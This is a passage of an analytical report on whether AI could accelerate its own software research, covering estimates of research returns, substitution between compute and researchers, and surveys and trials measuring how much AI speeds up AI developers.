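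Counts of authors have the opposite problem if they leave out people whose work contributes to progress. Computer vision, for example, has benefited from research on chips, optimisation and other kinds of machine learning. The number of authors in a new field often grows very fast because it starts near zero, while the wider group of contributors grows more slowly, so counting the wider group would raise r. Effort may also grow more slowly than any headcount, because when a field expands quickly, its newest researchers may be less productive than its first ones.

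Ignoring compute causes a larger bias. Suppose researchers, experimental compute and efficiency all triple each year. Dividing progress by the growth in researchers gives an r of 1, but this credits the researchers with everything the extra compute contributed. If researchers account for a third of research spending and the inputs combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, adding researchers alone gives an r of only about 1/3. The lower value applies to a replacement model in which compute stays fixed. Chan and colleagues recognise that r should be lower when only labour grows, and Davidson and Houlden reduced their estimate for the same reason. Ho and Whitfill divide progress by growth in the number of authors, so their figures are likely to be too high for such a model.

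The estimates also mostly measure training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run a trained model. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running AI at a given level of ability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. If all of that came from software, and effort tripled each year, r would be between 2 and 6, again depending on the task. However, some of it came from cheaper hardware. Chan and colleagues also point out that nobody knows whether research has similar returns in training and in running models, or how to combine the two into one measure.

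Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, including better tools for models to use, so they understate past progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to models that reason at length before answering was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute, though such models cost much more to run.

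Efficiency is also a poor measure of abilities that earlier systems didn't have. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown calculated that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. They warned that this figure could greatly understate progress. An older method might need an astronomical amount of compute to do something researchers first achieved with a newer one, and a measurement that starts with that first success misses this improvement.

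Some of these errors raise the estimates and others lower them, so there is no simple correction. The bias from compute matters most for the question of whether software could improve explosively on a fixed number of chips. Dividing credit between the two inputs may not be enough to correct this bias, because many algorithmic improvements seem to work better with more compute.

### Gains that grow with scale

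Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They started with a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to make equally good predictions. Most changes made less than a twofold difference.

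The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains gives a modern model 21.7 times as efficient as one from before 2017, but the measured difference was 7.9 times. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76 times. Over eleven years, that means efficiency grew roughly 1.5-fold a year, compared with the 2.8-fold that Ho and colleagues found.

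Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found a likely reason for the gap. They compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced after 2017. For each design, prediction error falls as compute rises:

error above the minimum possible = constant × compute^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's error falls faster as compute increases, so every tenfold increase in its training compute makes it about 2.4 times more efficient relative to the LSTM. In the experiments, its efficiency advantage rose from about 8-fold at a fairly high error to 29-fold at a lower one. Replacing the other modern components with older versions hardly changed the exponent.

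Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate these gains:

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in doublings. At a very small scale, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

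This creates a problem for the growth-rate method. Suppose researchers stop inventing anything, and companies train the same kind of Transformer with more compute every year. Measured against an LSTM, the models' efficiency still appears to grow by 63% a year. If research effort triples each year, the method gives an r of 0.44, even though research has contributed nothing new. Measured against a standard modern Transformer, the same models' efficiency doesn't grow, so r is zero. Both comparisons are correct, but neither gives a value of r that would apply if AI did the research on a fixed stock of chips.

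The results also make progress look much less smooth. The Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the total gain, measured in doublings, and everything else in the table combined gives less than a tenfold gain. If one discovery produced most of the progress in a decade, the average rate of progress is a poor guide to what the next decade of research will find, whether people or AI systems do the research.

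Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 models from experiments whose largest models had 29 million parameters and took roughly 100,000 times less compute. If the gap between the two exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger, with the small-scale results held fixed, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, or about 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold per year. An LSTM with better settings might also have done better at large scale, since researchers have spent far more time learning how to scale Transformers.

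Ho and colleagues considered algorithmic progress whose benefits grow with scale and judged it negligible. When they let the exponents in their statistical model change over time, the estimated changes were tiny, and a version with only this kind of progress fitted the data about as badly as one with no algorithmic progress at all. But their data came from models that other people had trained for different purposes, with compute and algorithms improving together, which makes it hard to tell a better algorithm from one that merely benefits more from scale. The controlled experiments are more convincing on this point because they show directly that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, at least at small scale. The exact size of the effect in the largest models remains uncertain.

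### Would progress stop without more compute?

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show why this matters. Researchers usually assume that

capability = A · T

where T is training compute. They then calculate A by dividing measured capability by compute. In this model, better algorithms can keep improving AI forever without any more chips. An extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) · T

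where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Algorithms now help only as long as there is enough compute to take advantage of them.

Suppose compute, T, is 1,000 and the quality of the algorithms, A, is 100, which makes capability 100,000. If AI researchers make the algorithms ten times better, capability rises to a million, as in the usual model. If they then make the algorithms another ten times better, capability stays at a million until the company adds compute, because A has passed T. If the company then doubles its compute, capability quadruples, because the added compute also lets it use better algorithms that it already has.

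Past data could easily fail to show this limit. If A has always been above T, dividing capability by compute gives T, so measured efficiency grows exactly as fast as compute. If compute grew fourfold a year and research effort grew threefold, the growth-rate method would give an r of about 1.3. That is above the threshold for acceleration, yet progress would stop as soon as compute stopped growing.

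Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that AI research works this way, and they give a good reason it might not. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that work well at large scale and had little reason to look for ones that make better use of a fixed amount. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could direct their efforts differently, as many university researchers with small budgets already do. Gundlach and colleagues found slow progress at small scale, which may be partly because the leading companies cared little about progress at that scale.

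A fixed amount of compute can still be large. A company that stopped adding chips today could still train very large models, so it would keep the benefits that the Transformer and similar inventions bring at that scale. It would miss the extra gains from moving to an even larger scale. It might also find new inventions harder to recognise, because an algorithm that depends on scale can look unimpressive in the small experiments researchers use to decide what to try next.

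## How is the ease of substitution in research estimated?

Returns to research describe what happens when research effort grows, but effort combines inputs that may grow at very different rates. If AI replaced every researcher at a company, cognitive labour could increase a thousandfold while the company's stock of chips stayed almost the same. The resulting rise in research effort would depend on σ between cognitive labour and experimental compute. Economists have tried to measure this σ at AI companies and obtained contradictory results. For σ between research tasks, which matters while people still do some of the work, forecasters rely on evidence from other kinds of work or on their own judgement.

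### Borrowed values

| Model | σ between tasks | ρ | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Jones | 0.5 | −1 | Studies of how people's contributions combine in research |
| Jones and Tonetti | 0.5 | −1 | Assumption |
| Davidson (2023) | 0.67 | −0.5 | Economic evidence of limited relevance |
| AI Futures Model | About 0.33 | About −2 | Its developers' choice |
| Kwa | 0 | Minus infinity | Deliberately cautious assumption |

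Only Benjamin Jones's value comes from evidence about research.

To measure σ between tasks, an economist would need to see how a laboratory's spending shifts when one task becomes cheaper. For example, coding agents have made it much cheaper to write code, but not necessarily to decide which experiment to run. If σ is below 1, coding should then take a smaller share of the research budget, as in Baumol's cost disease. But AI companies don't publish their research budgets by task, and the tasks change as the tools improve.

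Arguments about labour and compute also started from an estimate for manufacturing plants. In 2014, the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated how easily capital and labour substitute for each other in these plants, and found a σ below 1. It isn't clear why the same value should hold for chips that run AI experiments. Factories also change their ratio of workers to machines fairly modestly, whereas AI could multiply the cognitive labour per chip many times over.

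### The ceiling when compute is fixed

Let E be experimental compute, L cognitive labour and α the weight on compute. Research effort is then

R = [α·E^ρ + (1−α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Suppose E, L and R all start at 1, E stays there, and L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves

maximum R = α^(1/ρ)

With α at 0.5, the maximum research effort is 2 when ρ is −1, 4 when ρ is −0.5, and 32 when ρ is −0.2. The table shows how quickly research effort approaches each maximum.

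| Increase in cognitive labour | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | ρ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 32 | No limit |

As with machines and people in the task models, σ makes a large difference only when one input has far outgrown the other, and that hasn't yet happened at any AI company. Duplicated work lowers all of these gains. If λ is 0.6, progress can be at most 1.5, 2.3 and 8 times as fast under ceilings of 2, 4 and 32.

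σ also changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a company whose AI can fully replace its researchers and whose compute stays fixed. In the notation used so far, software progress keeps accelerating under these conditions:

- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as in the simplest replacement model.
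- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight, 1−α, has to be above 1. With equal weights, r would have to exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be below 0, so that ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

If β were below 0, progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers and no AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so in their model a software-only explosion is a realistic possibility only if σ is at least 1.

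### Inferring σ from what AI companies buy

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the way AI companies responded to changing prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company chooses the cheapest combination of staff and compute for a given amount of research, its choices follow the equation

ln(research compute / staff) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

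Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, the company uses about 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and compute's share of its budget falls. If σ is 1, it uses twice as much and the share stays the same. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much and the share rises. The change in the share therefore shows whether compute and employees are substitutes or complements, as long as the company responds to prices in this way.

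The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. The main regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years listed add up to only 25. Whitfill and Wu put the figures together from several kinds of source:

- **Staff** numbers come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees.
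- **Wages** come from DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and OpenAI's from 2016 to 2018. Job advertisements, salary websites and news reports fill the gaps.
- **Compute prices** are the rental rates for the chips each company probably used at the time.
- **Training compute** comes from Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up for each company and year.
- **Research compute** is the weakest part of the data. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every company in every year.

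If the true ratio were fixed at a value other than a third, the estimate of σ would stay the same, because the constant term in the equation would absorb the error. A ratio that changed over time could badly bias the estimate.

### Two opposite results

The basic version of the model treats research compute itself as the input. It gives a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour substitute for each other very easily. When the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much compute per employee.

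But the amount of compute that a useful experiment needs may grow as models grow. A run that taught researchers something about GPT-2 may be too small to be informative about a much larger model. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

near-frontier experiments = x · (research compute / training compute)

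Here x is the factor by which researchers can shrink an experiment and still learn enough from it. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

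The results differ because the prices of the two inputs have moved in opposite directions. Raw compute became cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could replace labour. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. If chips halve in price while the largest run grows tenfold, an experiment at 1% of that run's size costs five times as much. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on an input that is getting more expensive probably can't easily replace it.

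Whitfill and Wu also tried different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

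(The last row is meant to deal with changes, such as better research methods, that could raise both wages and the use of compute. It relies only on the part of the price ratio that follows general wages for skilled workers near each company.)

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the raw-compute estimate drops to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. With a standard error of about 0.1, the true value could easily be 1. The estimate from 2020 onwards isn't clearly different from 1 either. If σ were 0.89, research effort would have a ceiling, but with equal weights that ceiling would be more than 300 times the starting level.

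The near-frontier estimates depend heavily on the assumed ratio, though they look more stable. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so one of the two inputs never changes. Training compute is also on both sides of the regression. This helps explain why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation, and it leaves little of it for prices to explain. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

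Whitfill and Wu don't say firmly which version is right. The data are better for raw compute, but if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the result so much. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Both versions also assume that companies can hire people and rent chips freely at market prices. A company that doubles its staff every year may be limited by how fast it can train newcomers, and one that gets chips through a partnership with a cloud provider may not pay the market rate. Either company would then buy more compute per employee for reasons unrelated to σ. The method also treats all labour as the same. At best, it could show what happens when a company hires more researchers of the usual kind, but AI researchers might be much faster or more capable.

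### Would compute hold AI researchers back?

Davidson argued in 2025 that limited compute probably wouldn't stop software progress from becoming much faster, partly because researchers can run smaller experiments. As algorithms improve, reaching a given level of capability takes less compute, so the same chips can run more experiments at that level.

More efficient software could remove the bottleneck even if σ is low. Suppose doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs to research then double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Whitfill and Wu's stricter condition for a σ below 1 doesn't apply here, because it covers the case where only the number of researchers grows.

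The estimate for raw compute would also change if software improvements cut the cost of experiments, because the effective price of compute would then have fallen faster than the price of chips. Accounting for this moves σ towards 1 but not below it. For instance, if software improved as fast as compute became cheaper relative to wages, the main estimate would fall from 2.58 to about 1.8.

Sceptics reply that researchers need to learn about the next model rather than the last one. If better algorithms make both experiments and the largest training runs more powerful, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Researchers could avoid this by holding the target capability constant for a while and looking for ways to reach it with less compute. That would help make AI cheaper to run, but it might help much less with making AI smarter, especially if the benefits of many good ideas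 appear only at large scale, as the Transformer's did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

Davidson also expects AI researchers to choose better experiments. Human researchers often run an experiment because it is easier than spending another week thinking about whether it will work. With almost unlimited cognitive labour, a company could plan each run for much longer and analyse the results more thoroughly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a similar argument about science in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They suggest that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful ones.

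Better experimental design should help, but it is hard to say by how much. Researchers run experiments partly because they can't predict the results, and more thought won't always remove that uncertainty. Some discoveries also depend on earlier results, so researchers have to wait for those results no matter how many people are working on the problem. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out that even an infinite number of excellent AI researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes.

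Waiting for results can severely limit progress. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a model, suggested by Philip Trammell, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because researchers do the work that is easiest to divide up first. In this model, multiplying research effort by ten million makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast, even before ideas get harder to find. If the usual function were set to respond the same way to a small increase in effort, progress would initially be well over 100,000 times as fast. More compute wouldn't necessarily remove this limit, because some experiments have to be run one after another.

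The historical evidence about σ can be interpreted in different ways. Compute for AI has grown much faster than the number of AI researchers since 2012. If compute per researcher had risen 10,000-fold from a point where the two inputs had equal weight, a ρ of −0.5 would imply that compute's share of the research budget had fallen from 50% to about 1%. Yet AI companies still spend heavily on compute. Davidson accepts this as strong evidence against a low σ for raw compute, and he thinks ρ should be above −0.2 in that version of the model.

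The version with near-frontier experiments can explain the same spending, because companies need ever more compute just to keep the number of large experiments constant. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments should have fallen, yet algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed. But Davidson is comparing training runs with the world's total supply, and a single company that spends 100 times as much on its main model can also spend 100 times as much on experiments. At any scale, 500 experiments at 0.1% of the size of the main run cost half as much as that run. The leading companies may therefore never have had to reduce the number of near-frontier experiments they run.

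Another argument against a low ceiling is a thought experiment about a company that has as many chips as OpenAI but whose staff think ten times more slowly. It would probably make much less progress. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if extra thinking speed stopped helping at exactly the speed of today's human researchers. Sceptics can reply that researchers at AI companies already complain about a shortage of compute, whereas the slow thinkers would struggle to use the chips they had. That explains why extra speed would help today's researchers less than the slow thinkers, but not why the gain should stop at a factor of two or four. Davidson doubts that a compute bottleneck would have much effect before progress was about ten times as fast as it is today.

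### Using budgets to set the weights

The ceiling depends on α as well as ρ. Economists usually set α equal to compute's share of research spending, just as they weight inputs by spending when they measure growth in research effort.

Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up between 59% and 75% of research spending at a leading AI company, and use two thirds as their central estimate. For research across the whole economy, MacAskill and Moorhouse give cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 and equipment and other physical inputs 0.3, because data from the US National Science Foundation suggest that about 70% of research spending goes on labour. Davidson and Houlden use equal weights, which fall between these two estimates.

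| Weight on compute or equipment (α) | Ceiling at ρ = −1 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.5 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 | r needed for acceleration if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 412 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 3 |

The estimate of two thirds is evidence against a software-only explosion. When Ho and Whitfill use it to adjust for fixed compute, with σ at 1, all of their estimates of r fall below 1, including those that were well above 1 before the adjustment.

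MacAskill and Moorhouse use their weight to estimate how much more cognitive labour research would need for technology in general to advance ten times as fast. They set λ at 0.75. If thinking were the only input, research would immediately need about 21.5 times as much cognitive labour. With a weight of 0.7 on cognitive labour and no extra equipment, it would need about 80 times as much. To keep technology growing at a given rate after that, cognitive labour would have to grow 43% faster than if equipment didn't matter. They conclude that physical limits would slow progress but not prevent a very large acceleration.

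MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation sets σ to 1, so a shortage of equipment can never stop progress from speeding up further. With their other numbers and a fixed stock of equipment, the ceiling on research effort is high enough for a tenfold speed-up only if σ is above about 0.72. Benjamin Jones's σ of 0.5 describes something different, but if it applied here, research effort could rise only 3.3-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build more equipment and automate physical experiments, which would raise the ceiling, though probably more slowly than software could improve.

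The 70% figure also comes from research done mostly by people. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that labour's weight could be higher for AI, since cognitive work may be able to replace some of laboratories' non-labour spending. But if σ is below 1, labour's share of the budget would shrink as AI made labour plentiful, through the same effect Baumol noticed. A weight based on today's budgets therefore can't describe research after full automation unless σ is 1.

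### Experiments on labour and compute

Ho and Whitfill think economists have already learned most of what they can from existing data, so they recommend experiments. A company or research funder could randomly give some researchers more compute than others and measure how many useful algorithms each group finds. Random assignment would avoid the distortion that arises when managers give more compute to the best researchers or the most promising projects.

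They also want researchers to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make a lot of progress on limited compute. But the most informative test would need a training run as large as those of the leading companies, which very few organisations can afford.

Giving people more compute shows what compute adds, but σ also depends on what happens when labour changes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly vary both the number of researchers and the amount of experimental compute that each team gets. They recognise that this would be expensive and offer two cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or it could simply ask research managers how much more progress they would make with

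1. twice as many researchers and the same compute
2. twice as much compute and the same researchers
3. twice as much of both.

The answer to the third question would show λ, the effect of increasing all research effort together. The answers to the other two would show whether labour or compute has the larger weight.

One survey question isn't enough to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution. In the survey that Davidson and Houlden used, researchers said they would make 40% less progress with a tenth of the compute. If λ is 0.6, this answer fits a σ of about 2 with equal weights on compute and labor. It fits just as well with a σ of 1 and a weight of 0.37 on compute, or a σ of 0.5 and a weight of 0.15.

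Even with all three questions, the survey would probably provide little information about σ. Suppose λ is 1 and the two inputs have equal weight. Doubling the number of researchers then makes progress 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 1.37 times if σ is 0.67, and 1.41 times if σ is 1. Few managers could estimate progress precisely enough to distinguish these cases. Asking about 100 times as many researchers would distinguish them much better, since progress would be 2, 3.3 or 10 times as fast, but nobody has run a team like that.

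An experiment with AI labour looks like the most promising method. A company can't hire 100 times as many people for a few teams, but it could give some teams 100 times as much AI labour while holding their experimental compute fixed. The results would still be hard to interpret if the AI couldn't do everything a researcher does, because a small gain could come from a shortage of human judgement rather than compute. The company could check this by also giving some of the same teams more compute. If they then made much faster progress, compute was probably the bottleneck.

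## Does the speed-up measured so far amount to self-sustaining acceleration?

AI companies have published few experiments of this kind, but some publish staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Cunningham and colleagues used one such figure to test whether AI research has already entered a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. In September 2026, their rough answer was no. In November, METR (2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. That estimate puts AI research closer to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but progress can double in speed without reaching it.

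### Three links in the loop

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself only if a gain comes back around this loop larger than it started. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three terms:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

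Each response is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In the simplest replacement model, the last two terms multiply to 1, so acceleration sustains itself only if r is above 1. When AI only assists people, the last two terms can multiply to much less than 1, and then even a fairly high r isn't enough.

To put numbers on this, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. If better algorithms have the same effect as extra compute, the third term is 6.5. With their estimate of 1 for r, that leaves the middle term:

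1 × 6.5 × response > 1, so response > 0.15

Each extra index point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code, at a time when studies hadn't clearly shown any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff put their uplift from Mythos Preview, another Claude model, at about fourfold. Spread evenly over 16 points, that comes to

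ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% a point. The three terms then multiply to 0.56, well short of 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true value lower still. Pairing one model's score with a survey about another also adds some error. In a later METR note, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

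### A higher r would reverse the answer

The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, r is then 2.1, and the threshold falls to 1/(2.1 × 6.5), or about 7% a point, so 9% is enough. It becomes enough once r passes about 1.8, which corresponds to efficiency growing sevenfold a year.

But a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency doesn't fit well with the other numbers. At 6.5 points per unit, it would add 15 points a year without any extra compute. Opus 4.8 came out more than a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scores only 16 points higher, so growth in compute would explain almost none of the difference. Either efficiency grew less than tenfold a year, or an index point takes a bigger gain in efficiency than the calibration assumes. In the second case, the third term is below 6.5 and the threshold goes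 back up.

### Why fourfold labour isn't fourfold research

A bigger problem is that Cunningham and colleagues get the 9% by treating uplift in people's work as a rise in total research effort, which also depends on experimental compute. They mention the problem but don't adjust for it.

The adjustment depends on the weight given to labour. Based on researchers' share of past development costs, that weight would be about a third, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed 0.55, with 0.45 for compute. The table uses a Cobb-Douglas function, on the assumption that all of the uplift occurred over the same 16 points.

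| Uplift in researchers' output | Gain per point if labour were the only input | With a weight of 0.55 | With a weight of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 2.5 times | 5.7% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| 4 times | 8.7% | 4.8% | 2.9% |

None of the adjusted figures reaches even the 7% threshold. With fourfold uplift, r would have to exceed 3.2 if labour's weight is 0.55, and 5.3 if that weight is a third.

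Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle term without asking anyone about uplift. Older studies of the trade-off between training and running AI imply that one index point is equivalent to about 15% to 30% more inference compute. Multiplying that percentage by inference's share of research spending gives the increase in research effort per point. If the share is 5%, the increase is at most 1.5%. Reaching 15% would require companies to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI. This method also gives a result far below the threshold, although companies publish almost nothing about the share and the studies are out of date.

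The strongest reason to distrust all these low figures is that they are averages. Cunningham and colleagues expect each index point to add more to research than earlier points did, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If uplift doubled over the last four points, the recent gain in labour would be about 17% a point. With labour weighted at 0.55, total effort would grow by 9.5% a point. That would still be too little for self-sustaining acceleration if r is 1, but enough if r is 2.1.

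### What studies of uplift have found

The most careful early measurement found that AI slowed developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%.

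METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though neither result clearly differs from zero. By then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them by hand, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speed-up, because the missing tasks were often the ones where AI would have helped most.

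Because trials were getting harder to run, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. The gap may arise because people use AI for tasks that are quick to do but not worth much, such as making a dashboard they could have managed without. Value is the better measure for growth models, because research effort should count only work that contributes to progress.

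All of these answers are self-reported. Participants remembered an uplift of 1.3 times for March 2025, when developers in the first trial were slower with AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR also examined the seven people who had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

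Anthropic's figures are higher. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true uplift to be somewhat lower. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

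*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that by October, users of Anthropic's best internal model put their uplift at about 12 times on average, double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months before. These figures came from informal Slack polls. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR treated them as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort.

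A newer kind of trial compares one AI model with another, so nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

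This measures the gain from moving to a more capable model, which is close to what the middle term of the condition requires. If Fable 5 scores less than about four index points above Opus 4.6, the gain in labour exceeded 15% per point. With a labour weight of 0.55, total research effort passes the threshold only if the gap is about two points or less. But this was a single optimisation task with an easily measured result, the kind of work that suits AI best, so the gain across all research is probably smaller.

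### From lines of code to research

Anthropic also measures how much code its engineers merge, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude had written more than 80% of the company's merged code by May. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality.

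In a METR note, Kwa tries to work out what the extra code is worth. He assumes that researchers used to spend half of their time coding and that AI doesn't help with anything else. With a Cobb-Douglas function, eight times as much code raises a researcher's output by

8^0.5 = 2.83

He then lets σ between coding and other research work vary. The answer hardly changes, because researchers shift their time when coding gets faster:

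| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If σ is low, researchers have little use for more code and spend most of their time on other work. They could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free up a lot of time. If σ is high, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code. In both cases, uplift is between about 2.5 and 3.

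Evidence about σ between research tasks is scarce, but the calculation provides some. If σ were 0, even infinitely fast coding could at most double the amount of code, because researchers would need twice as much of everything else to go with it. Kwa thinks researchers still spend more than 17% of their time coding, so σ is probably at least 0.5, well above the 0 in his February forecast.

The uplift depends much more on the share of time that researchers used to spend coding than on σ, and Kwa's 50% for that share is only a typical guess among the people he asked. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%.

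The extra code may also be worth less than the old code. If AI mostly speeds up code that matters little, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote 1.83 times as many lines for a given task, by a rough central estimate. Adjusting for that as well lowers uplift to about 2. Researchers may also write code because it is fun to do with AI, or build tools they barely need. But if AI made the rest of their work 1.3 times as fast, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2.

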